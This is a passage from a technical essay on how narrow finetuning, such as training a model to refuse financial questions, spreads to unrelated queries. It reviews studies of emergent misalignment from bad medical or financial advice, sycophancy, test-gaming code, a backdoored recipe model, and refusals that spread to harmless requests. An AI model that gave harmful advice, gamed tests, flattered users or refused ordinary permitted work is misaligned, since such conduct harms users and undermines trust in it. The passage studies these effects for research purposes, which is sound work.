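
The other remedy is to penalise the model for changing on queries outside the topic. Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, measures how far one set of probabilities $p$ is from another, $q$. For the next token $v$,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_v p(v) \log \frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

The divergence is zero when the finetuned and original models give the same probabilities. Suppose the original model opens its answer about soup with a refusal 1% of the time. Treating all other openings as a single outcome, the divergence is about 0.004 if finetuning raises this rate to 2%, and 3.8 if it raises it to 90%. The penalty is therefore small for slight shifts and large when refusal becomes the usual response.

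An office that used both remedies would minimise

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,y) \in D_{\text{topic}}} \log p_\theta(y \mid x) \;-\; \mu \sum_{(x,y) \in D_{\text{contrast}}} \log p_\theta(y \mid x) \;+\; \beta \sum_{x \in D_{\text{out}}} D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, p_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the ordinary finetuning loss on the financial questions and their refusals, and the second is the same loss on the contrast examples. Setting the second term's weight $\mu$ to 1 is the same as mixing the contrast examples into the training set, and a larger $\mu$ makes each one count for more. The third term measures the divergence between the model in training, $\theta$, and the original, $\theta_0$, on prompts from outside the topic. The more strongly the office wants to keep the original behaviour, the larger it sets the weight $\beta$ on this term. In practice,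 the software calculates the divergence at each token of an answer and averages the results.

The penalty takes little compute with LoRA. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) explain in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* that running the same text again with the adapter switched off gives the original model's probabilities.

The two remedies are more alike than they look. Lambert, in a lecture on reinforcement learning, notes that minimising the supervised finetuning loss is the same as minimising a KL divergence from the source of the training answers. If the office let the original model write its contrast answers, the second term would, on average, equal

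$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_{\theta_0} \,\|\, p_\theta\big) + \text{constant}$$

which is the penalty with the two models swapped. The remedies differ more when the answers come from somewhere else. The model then also learns the style and faults of whoever wrote them, whereas the KL penalty only pulls it back towards what it did before. This has a side benefit if the out-of-topic prompts include some that the original model refuses, such as a request for help with poisoning someone. The penalty would preserve those refusals as well, while a contrast set made up entirely of helpful answers could weaken them.

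### Seven methods compared

In their main experiment, Azarbal and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice, aiming for a model that gave harmful answers to medical questions and good answers to everything else. The task has the same structure as the office's, because the model has to learn a behaviour on one topic and keep it there, though nobody would want to deploy the resulting model. They marked the boundary with about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. They deliberately kept this set small and didn't try to cover every subject where harmful answers might appear.

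They tried seven ways of using these examples:

- mixing them into the training data, with or without extra weight
- a KL penalty computed on them
- a penalty for changing the model's internal activations on them
- gradient projection, which removes from each training step the part that lies along the gradient of the loss on the alignment examples
- direct preference optimisation (DPO), a form of preference training
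- Safe LoRA, which adjusts the finished adapter using the difference between the base model and its safety-trained version
- O-LoRA, which trains one adapter on the task and another on the alignment examples, and keeps them from using the same directions in the weights

A model judge scored each answer from 0 to 100. The untrained model's answers never scored below 80, so Azarbal and colleagues counted any lower score as misaligned. They plotted the share of misaligned medical answers against the share of aligned answers to general questions.

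Every method involved a trade-off between general alignment and learning the medical behaviour. Simply mixing in alignment examples slightly lowered general alignment. Giving those examples enough extra weight raised it, but the model learnt less of the medical behaviour. The KL penalty and DPO gave the best combinations of the two, and longer training with the penalty improved the combination further. Safe LoRA did worst of the methods plotted, and O-LoRA did so badly that it was left off the plot.

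For the greatest-common-divisor model, the contrast data were replies correcting users who had named the wrong capital city. Gradient projection did best here, although the KL penalty and the activation penalty also looked promising. The 95% confidence intervals were wide, even with six training runs per method, so the ranking is uncertain. The evidence that the simple penalty outperforms more elaborate methods therefore comes mostly from the medical experiment, where results varied little between runs.

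Azarbal and colleagues attribute the poor result from mixing to the 300 answers, which the original model hadn't written. Mixing them in taught the model the peculiarities of that dataset, while the penalty held it to its previous behaviour on the same prompts. The answers may also have been poor examples, because they came from a preference dataset, in which the preferred answer only has to be better than the alternative. A more varied set of safety examples worked better when mixed in. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a small, flawed contrast set isn't enough, but weaker evidence about mixing in general.

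### When mixing worked

Kaczér and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 5,400 examples of subtly harmful answers in one field at a time (medicine, law, security or code) and mixed in ordinary answers to harmless questions. The results for medicine were:

| | Harmful answers to medical questions | Harmful answers to general questions |
|---|---|---|
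| Original model | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Harmful medical data only | 51.7% | 19.8% |
| With KL penalty, weight 0.03 | 52.5% | 10.3% |
| With KL penalty, weight 0.1 | 35.8% | 1.6% |
| With KL penalty, weight 0.3 | 6.6% | 0.0% |
| With 5% random ordinary examples | 52.0% | 4.4% |
| With 5% selected ordinary examples | 52.4% | 1.5% |

An extra 5% is about 270 examples, slightly fewer than Azarbal and colleagues used. Adding these examples, chosen at random, removed more than three quarters of the harmful answers to general questions and left the medical behaviour intact. The KL penalty could remove as many, but only by weakening the medical behaviour.

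The number of examples doesn't explain the disagreement. The ordinary examples, which covered a wide range of subjects, may explain part of it. The scoring also differed. Kaczér and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned only if it scored below 30 and was reasonably coherent, so a mildly bad answer scoring 60 would have counted against a method in the other study but not in theirs. Their general test used the standard eight questions in three formats each, and each figure comes from a single training run.

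Azarbal and colleagues computed their KL penalty on the alignment examples, whereas Kaczér and colleagues computed theirs on the harmful training data, where it directly opposes the behaviour the model is supposed to learn. On an arithmetic task with redefined symbols, where a plus sign might mean multiplication, accuracy reached 30% to 38% with ordinary finetuning but stayed at 0% or 1% with the penalty. On questions in Faroese, the score rose from 41.6% to 44.6% with the penalty. If an office applied the penalty to its financial questions, the model might never learn to refuse, because a refusal is very unlike what the original model would say to someone asking about index funds. The third term of the combined loss therefore uses only prompts from outside the topic.

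To choose the best ordinary examples, Kaczér and colleagues deliberately misaligned models on other datasets, then selected answers to which these models gave a much lower probability than the original model did. An early version picked many refusals, which made the finetuned model's general answers less coherent, so they filtered out answers with words such as "sorry" near the start. Averaged over the four fields, the selected examples cut harmful general answers by 94.3%. In a 32-billion-parameter model, the selected examples beat random ones on medicine (7.9% against 11.3%) and code, but did slightly worse on law and security. The office could adapt the method by training a throwaway model that refuses too much and selecting the ordinary answers to which it gives the lowest probability. These would show roughly where the habit spreads most easily.

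Kaczér and colleagues also tested random examples with answers written by the original model. In the smaller model, these reduced harmful answers about as much as the ready-made answers did. This fits poorly with the idea that mixing fails because someone else wrote the answers, although the ready-made answers already worked in this experiment, leaving little to improve.

### Why a small update can spread

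Many rules can fit the training data equally well, so fit alone doesn't determine which one a model will learn. *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, by Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues at Google, New York University and Northwestern University, addresses part of this question. It proves that under certain conditions, finetuning on a few examples must change a model's outputs on other inputs. The paper calls this spillover and defines it as half the average squared change in the output on off-topic inputs. Like drawdown, spillover counts a change in any direction, so it is broader than leakage.

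A model with two weights shows how the proof works. It computes a refusal score, $\theta_1 \cdot (\text{is a question}) + \theta_2 \cdot (\text{is about finance})$, and both weights start at zero. The office trains it to give a score of 1 to a financial question, which has both features. Any weights that add up to 1 fit perfectly. With $(0, 1)$ the model refuses only finance, and with $(1, 0)$ it refuses every question. Gradient descent moves both weights equally, because the only training example has both features, so it ends at $(0.5, 0.5)$. The soup question has only the first feature and now scores 0.5, so half of the change has spread to it even though the data did not require this. If the office adds soup as a contrast example with a target of 0, the only weights that fit both examples are $(0, 1)$.

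For a larger model, the features become gradients, which show how each weight affects the output for a given input. Training on a few examples moves the weights almost entirely along the gradients of those examples. The theorem says that, for some constant $c$,

$$\text{spillover} \;\geq\; c \left( \frac{\gamma \, \lVert r_0 \rVert}{\sigma_{\max}} \right)^2$$

Here $\lVert r_0 \rVert$ is the distance between the original outputs and the new targets, and $\sigma_{\max}$ is the most that the training outputs can change per unit of movement in the weights, so $\lVert r_0 \rVert / \sigma_{\max}$ is the least distance that the weights must move. The overlap $\gamma$ is the smallest typical change in off-topic outputs per unit of movement, over all the directions in which the training examples can push the weights. In the two-feature model, $\gamma^2$ is ½, $\lVert r_0 \rVert$ is 1 and $\sigma_{\max}^2$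 is 2. The squared expression is then ¼, which equals the squared change in the score for soup.

The proof covers models with many layers, but its conditions are restrictive. It assumes a squared-error loss, not the log loss used for language models, and weights that stay close to their starting values. Because $\gamma$ depends on whichever direction has the least off-topic effect, the guarantee weakens as the training set grows. If any of the directions has no off-topic effect, $\gamma$ is zero and the theorem guarantees nothing. For an office with 2,000 examples, $\gamma$ may well be zero, but its model could still leak.

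Awasthi and colleagues tested the idea on artificial data with simple models, the most complex of which had a single attention layer. They pretrained each model on two populations of inputs, changed the labels of 32 examples from the first and measured how much the outputs changed on the second. This spillover rose with the overlap between the two populations. When they trained the attention model on examples from both populations, it fitted both well, so the spillover wasn't due to a lack of capacity. This is the same result as adding soup to the two-feature model.

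They also tried penalising movement in the weights. The weights moved much less, but large overlaps still produced large spillover. So an office can't rely on a low learning rate or a small adapter to keep a habit on its topic. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property* (2026) cites earlier work in which a rank-1 adapter, the smallest possible, caused emergent misalignment. The KL penalty restricts outputs instead of weights, so this result isn't evidence against it.

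Distance from the training examples doesn't predict spillover by itself. In a third experiment, Awasthi and colleagues moved the second population further from the training examples, and spillover increased. But they did this by making the inputs more spread out, and in a linear model larger inputs produce larger changes in the output for the same change in the weights. The result doesn't show that unrelated queries are as much at risk as near ones, so it doesn't overturn the advice to test near queries. In the model-editing experiment described earlier, near queries changed about twice as often as random ones.

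### What equal fit leaves unexplained

The equal-fit argument shows that leakage is possible, but not that it is likely. The rule "refuse these 500 questions and no others" also fits the data, yet finetuned models rarely follow it. Something other than fit must therefore favour the broader rules, perhaps that they are easier to learn.

The argument also doesn't explain why the amount of leakage varies so much among models whose training data all left the boundary unstated. Unnecessary calls rose far more in Qwen3-1.7B than in Qwen3-4B, although both trained on the same tool-calling data with the same gap. They also became rarer as the set of Lean searches grew, although every example still contained a call. Emergent misalignment is similarly uneven. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property* cites reports of it in models with only half a billion parameters, while Schreiber and Goldstein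 found it consistently only in very large ones.

Someone who holds the view can reply that this variation is to be expected, because if the finetuning data don't determine the rule, it must depend on other things, including what the model learnt earlier. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) provide direct evidence in *Model Spec Midtraining*. Before finetuning, they trained models on synthetic documents discussing a specification of how the model should behave. Two models with identical finetuning could then adopt different values, depending on which specification the documents discussed. Whatever else influences the rule, a developer can remove the ambiguity by adding data that the broad rule doesn't fit. The successes with near-miss tool examples and mixed-in ordinary answers support this.

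This reply lets the view explain almost any result, which makes it hard to test. If contrast examples work, a proponent can say that they specified the boundary, and if they fail, as the 300 alignment examples did, that the boundary was still underspecified somewhere, since no finite dataset can specify it completely. For a clearer test, a researcher could calculate the overlap between the gradients for financial refusals and those for various off-topic queries before training, predict which queries the refusals will spread to most, and then finetune the model and check. Awasthi and colleagues did the equivalent for their small models and say that language models still need a detailed study.

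## The view that the behaviour attaches to text shared by every prompt

If training on financial refusals also changes the answer about soup, the two queries must have something in common inside the model. The most obvious candidate is the text around them, because the chat markers, the system prompt and any tool description are the same in all 500 training examples and in every prompt staff send later. On this view, finetuning attaches the refusal to that shared text, so the model refuses whenever the text is present.

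### How later tokens use earlier ones

A model processes text in layers, and tokens exchange information through a step called attention. In each layer, every token $j$ gets two lists of numbers, a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$. The token at position $t$ also gets a query vector $q_t$ (unrelated to a user's query), which the model compares with the keys of all tokens up to that point:

$$o_t = \sum_{j \le t} a_{tj}\, v_j, \qquad a_{tj} = \frac{e^{q_t \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_{i \le t} e^{q_t \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d}}}$$

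Here $d$ is the length of a key. The keys determine how much weight $a_{tj}$ each earlier token receives, and the values determine what that token contributes to the output $o_t$.

A token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so its keys and values never change once the model has calculated them. Software stores them in the KV cache so that the model doesn't have to recalculate them for every new token. The prompt can influence the answer only through this cache, except that the output at the last prompt token determines the answer's first token. Finetuning can therefore change an answer by changing the keys and values the model calculates for the prompt, or by changing how the model uses them as it writes.

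### Before and after the question

Some of the shared text comes before the user's question and some after it. Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?* that template tokens before the question can't contain information about it. Their keys and values are the same whether the question is about soup or shares. The markers after the question can attend to it, so a change stored there could affect only finance questions or all questions.

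A change attached to the text before the question could still affect some topics more than others. Suppose, as a simplification, that it adds 6.1 to the log-odds of refusal, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, on every query. The original probabilities below are invented.

| Query | Refusal before training | Refusal after training |
|---|---|---|
| Should I move my savings into index funds? | 2% | 90% |
| Write a history essay on the crash of 1929 | 0.5% | 69% |
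| How do I make lentil soup? | 0.01% | 4% |

An equal push towards refusal on every prompt makes the model seem to have learnt the topic imprecisely, because the original model was already more likely to refuse some questions than others. In real models the push is less uniform, since the question can affect how strongly later tokens attend to the opening ones.

The way weights are updated also gives a reason to expect training to use the shared text. The update to a layer's weights sums contributions from every token, and each contribution depends on that token's input to the layer. An opening marker provides the same input in all 500 examples, so its contributions can accumulate, while a word such as "mortgage" might occur in only 30. In the two-weight model of the previous section, the shared text would correspond to the feature "is a question", which accounted for half of the change.

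### Swapping the caches

Loos and Eberle tested where finetuned behaviours are located by having one model write an answer from a cache computed by another. They used Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, and trained a separate LoRA adapter for each of twelve tasks. If the original model shows a behaviour when it uses the finetuned model's cache, that cache is enough to produce it. If the finetuned model loses the behaviour when it uses the original model's cache, the behaviour depended on the finetuned model's cache.

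They swapped the caches for three sets of tokens. The smallest swap covered every prompt token except the last, the next covered the whole prompt, and the largest also covered the answer tokens as the model produced them. In all three, the receiving model chose the words of the answer.

| | Original model, finetuned cache | Finetuned model, original cache |
|---|---|---|
| **Conventions:** answering in German, writing in lower case, refusing harmless requests, reasoning step by step when told not to | Mostly showed the behaviour | Mostly lost it |
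| **Dispositions:** misalignment after bad medical, financial or sports advice; agreeing with false claims | Often showed it, especially after the larger swaps | Mostly lost it |
| **Capabilities:** extracting data into JSON, parsing sentences, transcribing Georgian and Hungarian words into phonetic symbols | Mostly did not show it, apart from some success with transcription | Mostly kept it, except for JSON and parsing after the largest swap |

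The exceptions included lower-case writing on Qwen2.5, which reached only about 48% in the original model, and step-by-step reasoning on Llama, which the trained model continued with the original cache. The original Llama sometimes reasoned this way too. Misalignment rates were low even after training. Qwen2.5 trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 7.2% of the time, while the original model gave them 4.8% of the time with the largest swap and never with its own cache.

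Loos and Eberle suggest that for conventions and dispositions, a LoRA adapter may act like a steering vector written into the prompt's representations, activating something the original model can already do. The original model can refuse or write German if asked, but it can't produce the private company codes for shipping records that the JSON task required, because they appeared only in the training data. This result for ordinary finetuning doesn't show the limit of what a cache can hold, since other researchers have trained caches specifically to carry reasoning ability.

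The office's refusals and abstentions resemble the conventions, although no task in the experiment involved abstention. The medical habit is harder to classify because deciding to open with a tool call is like a convention, but filling in the arguments correctly could be more like a capability, especially if the office expects search terms in a house style.

### Which tokens matter

Loos and Eberle then extended the swapped part of the cache one token at a time. At each step they calculated how far the receiving model's next-token probabilities were from those of the original model, $D_B$, and the finetuned model, $D_F$, and combined the two into a score:

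$$s = \frac{D_B}{D_F + D_B}$$

The score is 0 if the probabilities match the original model's and 1 if they match the finetuned model's. On Qwen2.5, when the original model received the finetuned model's cache, the score for several behaviours rose quickly during the system prompt, particularly at some template markers and at the model's own name. It then barely changed during the user's message and rose again at the markers before the answer, moderately for most conventions and by a large amount for the dispositions. The paper doesn't list refusal among the behaviours whose scores rose early.

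Qwen3.5 had no system prompt in these tests. For its conventions and dispositions, the score was still between 0.02 and 0.17 at the end of the user's message, and almost all of the shift came in the few template tokens after it. Those tokens can carry information about the question, so the behaviour could depend on the topic even though their text never changes.

The tokens with the largest effects were the same in every training example. Loos and Eberle take this as a sign that finetuning can attach a behaviour to a few tokens that appear consistently during training. But these tokens could have large effects for other reasons, since the last prompt token comes directly before the answer and models tend to attend strongly to the first tokens of any text. To test whether consistency matters, a researcher could train one adapter with a fixed system prompt and template and another with varied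 ones, then compare which positions have the largest effects.

The score compares probabilities along answers that the model supplying the cache wrote, so it doesn't show what the receiving model would write on its own. It can also change because the probabilities have moved away from those of both models. Still, the scores generally agreed with the behaviour rates from the three larger swaps.

### Stronger training

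The main experiments used one learning rate, 0.00001, at which the Qwen2.5 adapter trained to answer in German stopped doing so when it used the original model's cache. It still answered in German 64% of the time at 0.0001 and 86% of the time at 0.0002. Refusal on the same model persisted in 100% of answers at 0.0001.

Full finetuning had the same effect at lower learning rates. The German adapter had lost the behaviour at a learning rate of 0.00001, but a fully finetuned model kept it in 60% to 62% of answers at that rate and in 97% at 0.00003. Across the conventions that Loos and Eberle tested this way on Qwen2.5 and Llama, fully finetuned models kept 62% to 100% with the original model's prompt cache, while LoRA models kept 0% to 47%. LoRA rank mattered only at a higher learning rate. At 0.00005, German survived in 10% to 17% of answers for ranks up to 8, but in 65% at rank 512.

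The finetuned cache usually still produced the behaviour in the original model. With the LoRA cache, the original Qwen2.5 answered in German 78% to 97% of the time across the learning rates in this comparison. So stronger training seems to put the behaviour in both the cache and the processing of the answer. The cache from the strongest full finetuning carried less of the behaviour, and with it the original model answered in German only 21% of the time.

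An office therefore can't assume that using the original model's cache would remove an unwanted habit from its model. The cache might remove a habit instilled by gentle LoRA training but not one instilled by stronger training on the same examples. We also don't know whether the pattern holds in models with more than 8 billion parameters, the largest size tested here, or for behaviours broader than these twelve.

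### Blanket refusal and topic-bound refusal

The refusal task trained the model on 3,000 general instructions, each with a refusal as its target, and tested it on other harmless instructions. Refusing everything was the correct behaviour, so no query counted as off-topic. The results show where a blanket refusal attaches, but not whether a refusal trained only on finance would spread in the same way.

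The sycophancy task comes closer. In the training conversations, which were all about geography, the assistant agreed with the user's claims, half of which were false. The test then measured how often the model endorsed false claims about other subjects. When the finetuned Qwen2.5 and Llama models used the original's prompt cache, endorsement dropped to between 9% and 24% with LoRA but stayed between 45% and 80% with full finetuning. The spread of a narrow habit can therefore depend on the cache. But Loos and Eberle didn't report the matching rate for geography, so we can't tell whether using the original's cache removed only the spread or the whole habit.

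A refusal that stays confined to its topic could also attach to the markers after the question, so location alone doesn't explain leakage. Those markers are a natural place for a model to link the question's topic, such as finance, to the decision to decline. Research on the refusals that companies train into chat models suggests that something similar happens with harmful requests.

### Template tokens and ordinary refusals

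In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) removed the template tokens that normally follow the user's message and counted refusals of harmful requests.

| | With closing tokens | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat 7B | 100.0% | 85.3% |
| Llama 3 Instruct 8B | 96.0% | 58.9% |
| Qwen2 Instruct 7B | 98.0% | 81.3% |

Without the closing template tokens, the models refused less often but still refused some requests. Zhao and colleagues also found that the models' internal representations at the last token of the user's message grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful, while those at the last template token grouped mainly by whether the model was going to refuse. When a model wrongly refused a harmless request, its representation resembled those of other harmless requests at the first position and those of refused requests at the second.

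If the office's financial model behaves similarly, it could represent the soup question as unrelated to finance and still refuse it. In that case, leakage wouldn't mean that the model had failed to recognise the topic. To check this, an evaluator could train a simple classifier on the model's activations at the last word of each question and test whether it separates financial questions from others even when the model refuses both.

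Leong and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about location with six chat models. When a request was harmful, many attention heads (the separate units that carry out attention in each layer) shifted their attention from the request to the closing template tokens. Replacing the activations at those tokens with activations from a harmless request made the models more likely to start complying than making the same replacement at the request itself. These refusals therefore depend on the content of the request but also rely heavily on the template tokens, which are the same in every prompt.

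Two older studies appear to conflict with this view. One of them, *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (2024), replaced a single prompt template with each model's own and found only minor changes in how the layers separated malicious questions from normal ones. But a model could separate the questions before it reaches the template's closing tokens and still use those tokens to decide whether to refuse, as Zhao and colleagues found. The comparison also doesn't show what happens without a template, because the models had one in both cases.

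*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) instead locates the effect of safety training in the answer. The largest differences between Llama and Gemma models with and without safety training were in the first few answer tokens, and Llama 2 7B Chat began 96.1% of its answers to one set of harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". But a change in the first word can be caused by earlier tokens. In the smallest cache swap, the original model still mostly refused, even though it processed the last prompt token with its own weights and generated the first word itself.

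Comparing models trained with and without the template's chat markers gives less direct evidence. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, finetuned Gemma-2-2B on harmless instructions and always tested it with chat markers. On SORRY-Bench, its rate of complying with harmful requests rose from 16.0% to 53.2% when the training examples also had chat markers, but only to 28.7% when they didn't. On HarmBench, the model trained without markers complied more often than the one trained with them. The model trained without markers also improved much less at following ordinary instructions, so the missing markers seem to have weakened the effects of training in general.

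### Text that is constant in training but not in use

The simplest form of the view predicts that a behaviour will attach to any text that appears in every training example. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* by training Llama-3.1-8B on 6,000 conversations containing risky financial advice, all under the same arbitrary system message, such as "The session number is 849172." When they then asked general questions outside finance, 57.1% of answers were misaligned with the number present, and an average of 48.8% were still misaligned with other system prompts or none.

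Removing the number had little effect even though it appeared in every training example, so a behaviour doesn't necessarily attach to a piece of text just because every example contains it. The behaviour may have attached to the chat markers, which were never removed, or to nothing in the template.

The same work gives some reason to suspect that behaviours spread by attaching to the markers that open the assistant's turn. Zhao and colleagues trained models to show behaviours such as mentioning goblins in every answer, each under one of 15 system prompts, and tested whether the behaviour continued under others. They then replaced the finetuned model's activations at a few tokens with the original model's, one layer at a time. Replacing the activations up to the start of the user's message tended to remove more of a behaviour if it had stayed with its system prompt, while those at the assistant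 markers tended to matter more if it had spread to others. For example, in a model that had learnt to write code that passes only the visible tests, one replacement at those markers lowered the rate of this behaviour from 72% to 46%.

A behaviour can be confined to one system prompt and still spread between topics, as the financial-advice experiment shows. Zhao and colleagues repeated the training with a KL penalty for changing the model's answers when there was no system prompt. Misalignment fell from 48.8% to 3.3% without the session number but rose to 68.8% with it, on questions that still had nothing to do with finance. The penalty wouldn't help the office, where questions about shares and soup arrive under the same system prompt.

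### A test on the three habits

Nobody has yet swapped caches in a model trained on one topic and measured both the on-topic and off-topic rates. The office's three habits would make a reasonable test. A researcher would train one adapter per habit, using only on-topic examples, and one control adapter per topic, using ordinary answers to the same questions.

Each adapter would then answer on-topic, near and far queries twice, first with its own cache and then with the original model's keys and values at the template tokens. The possible results for the second run are:

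| On-topic rate | Off-topic rate | What it would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Stays high | Falls to the original's rate | The shared text carries the spread, and something else carries the habit on its topic |
| Falls | Falls | The shared text carries both |
| Stays high | Stays high | The spread doesn't rely on the shared text |

The first result would be the best evidence for the view. It would also suggest a remedy, since the office could run its adapter with the original model's cache for those tokens. The second result would match the blanket-refusal results at the low learning rate, but it wouldn't explain why the habit spreads.

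The researcher should test the text before and after the question separately. The finetuned model's later keys and values depend on how it processed the opening text, so if the researcher replaced only the opening entries after the cache was complete, traces of them would remain in the later entries. The receiving model therefore has to recalculate everything after the replaced part. Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) object more generally in *Multiple Streams of Knowledge Retrieval* that replacing activations overwrites information from earlier in the text. Their alternative, dynamic weight grafting, uses the finetuned weights only at chosen tokens. With LoRA, this would mean switching the adapter on only for the closing markers, for example.

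The reverse swap would test the fixed push directly. The researcher would run the original model with only the keys and values from before the question taken from the finetuned model. These are identical for every query. If the original model then refused questions about soup as well as shares, those keys and values would be enough to spread the habit. Comparing the change in the log-odds of refusal across queries would show how close the push is to constant.

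For the medical adapter, the text before the question includes a description of the search tool, which the researcher should replace separately from the chat markers. The scoring should distinguish between starting a call and filling in its arguments correctly, since the two may depend on different parts of the prompt. For the legal adapter, the scoring should also show whether replacing the shared text turns abstentions into refusals.

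These tests would need at least two learning rates. A researcher who used only a low rate might conclude that refusal spreads because of the text shared by every prompt, even though a model trained at ten times that rate would still refuse with that text removed.

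## The view that a general rule is easier to learn than a conditional one

Another view is that a model learns to refuse everything, even when refusing only financial questions would fit the training data equally well, because the general rule is easier to learn. The model only has to raise its probability of refusal, whereas refusing only financial questions also requires it to recognise the topic and make its answer depend on it. Where the habit attaches doesn't explain why the model would learn the general rule, because a refusal that attaches to the chat markers can still depend on the topic. Most of the evidence that general rules are easier to learn concerns emergent misalignment, and extending it to abstention, refusal and tool calls is conjecture.

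In the two-weight model described earlier, "easier" could mean closer to the starting point. The weights (0, 1), which make the model refuse only finance questions, are 1 away from that point. Gradient descent ends at (0.5, 0.5), which is only 0.71 away and fits just as well. However, (1, 0), which makes the model refuse every question equally, is as far away as (0, 1), so this example favours partial spread over complete spread.

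### When the topic test misfires

A conditional rule can also fail in a way that an unconditional one can't, because the model may not recognise a financial question as financial. Suppose the model gives the first token of the refusal a probability of $p_{\text{hit}}$ when it recognises the topic and $p_{\text{miss}}$ when it doesn't. If it misses a share $m$ of the training questions, the average loss on that token is

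$$L_{\text{cond}} = -(1-m)\log p_{\text{hit}} - m \log p_{\text{miss}}$$

In this invented example, the conditional rule gives refusal a probability of 0.95 on the 98% of financial questions it detects and 0.001 on the 2% it misses. The unconditional rule gives refusal a probability of 0.90 on every question.

| | Loss on the 98% | Loss on the 2% | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse if the topic is finance | 0.051 | 6.908 | 0.188 |
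| Always refuse | 0.105 | 0.105 | 0.105 |

The unconditional rule has the lower average loss even though it does worse on 98% of the questions. The conditional rule would have a lower average loss only if it missed fewer than about one question in 127. The opposite mistake, treating a soup question as a finance question, adds no training loss because the training set contains no questions about soup.

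Contrast examples can make the conditional rule fit the training data better than the general one. A model that opens with a refusal 90% of the time has at most a 10% chance of opening with the first word of a recipe, which adds at least 2.3 to the loss on each recipe. If the conditional rule handled the recipes correctly, about 18 of them among the 500 refusals would be enough.

A weakness of the argument is that a modern chat model can probably recognise most financial questions, especially the obvious ones that people tend to write for training sets. It could also avoid missing any by applying a looser test, since false alarms carry no penalty. A looser test would misclassify a history essay on the crash of 1929 as financial long before it misclassified a soup recipe. The argument therefore predicts more leakage on queries close to finance than on distant ones. This fits Qwen3-4B's unnecessary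 tool calls, but doesn't by itself explain why a model would refuse requests for recipes.

This view also suggests that trained habits should spread less in larger models, which should be better at recognising topics. Of the two Qwen3 models trained on tool calls, the larger did show less spread. But Schreiber and Goldstein found the opposite for emergent misalignment, with a correlation of 0.67 between model size and severity.

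### Forcing a narrow solution

Soligo and colleagues compared the two kinds of rule in *Narrow Misalignment Is Hard, Emergent Misalignment Is Easy*. Ordinary finetuning on bad medical advice made their models generally misaligned. They added a KL penalty for changing the model's behaviour on other subjects to force a narrow solution. The resulting models still gave bad medical advice but answered other questions well.

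They then found that the general solution was more efficient, meaning it fit the data with a smaller change to the weights, and more stable, meaning its fit survived better when they disturbed the solution. It also had a lower loss on the medical examples, even though both solutions had learnt to give bad medical advice. One of the researchers suggested in a comment that errors in the topic test might explain the difference in loss.

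These results are the best support for the view because they show that a narrow solution exists and that ordinary training leads to a different one. But some of the narrow solution's higher loss may have come from the KL penalty, since training had to satisfy two aims at once. Training the office's financial model with and without a penalty on off-topic prompts would allow the same comparison. If the narrow refusal were just as efficient and stable as the general one, this view would not explain why the model's refusals spread to other topics.

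In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for a narrow solution without adding a penalty. In Qwen2.5 and Phi-4 models, a lower loss on the narrow training data generally went with more harmful answers to other questions. They varied the learning rate during training to try to reach a different solution, but no run was much better aligned at a similar or lower loss. They acknowledge that their learning-rate schedules may all have led to much the same solution, so a better one could still exist.

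The order in which behaviours appear is harder to explain on this view. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, misalignment appeared after most of the narrow learning, so stopping training early usually avoided it and kept more than 90% of task performance. If gradient descent had reached the general rule first, misalignment and the narrow behaviour should have appeared together.

A model may begin learning the general and conditional rules together, even if one is easier to detect than the other. Nadaf measured how much the first training step on insecure code raised the log-probability of misaligned answers relative to aligned ones. Prompts that shifted more at the first step also tended to shift more over the next 375 steps, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.80. At the end, the models trained on insecure code still gave misaligned answers only 1.8% to 5.2% of the time. But the first step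 on ordinary chat data raised the relative log-probability of misaligned answers even more, so an early shift of this kind doesn't show that a model has begun to learn a general rule about behaving badly.

### Adding an obvious cue

If models learn general rules because recognising the topic is difficult, an obvious cue in the prompt should make a conditional rule easier to learn. A researcher tested this in a small follow-up to the work by Soligo and colleagues, training Qwen models on bad medical advice with an unusual system prompt, either "MEDICAL QUERY" or "FLAMINGO BURRITO".

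With Qwen's default system prompt, both models answered non-medical questions almost as well as the original model. When the researcher restored the training prompt, they were about as misaligned as a model trained in the ordinary way. On new medical questions, they gave bad advice with or without the training prompt. The models therefore seem to have learnt to misbehave when given either the odd training prompt or a medical question.

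This result shows that a model can learn a mostly narrow habit from data on one topic alone. But the nonsense phrase, which gave no information about the topic, worked about as well as the medical label, so easier topic recognition can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps training tied some of the bad behaviour to the strange prompt instead of to the model's general character. The experiment had only one training run per condition.

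The session-number experiment in the last section suggests the opposite, since removing the number did little to reduce misalignment on general questions. The two experiments differed in model, topic and prompt, and we don't know which difference mattered. An office could easily try training its refusals under an odd system prompt and then removing the prompt when the model is in use, but it would have to check both rates afterwards.

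Models can also learn a condition that is wider than the intended one. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) trained Qwen3-14B to add a toxic ingredient to about 30% of its fish recipes, with harmless recipes for other dishes as contrast examples. The model also gave dangerous advice outside recipes when a prompt mentioned the sea, so the condition it learned covered more than fish recipes.

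### A fixed relation between the two rates

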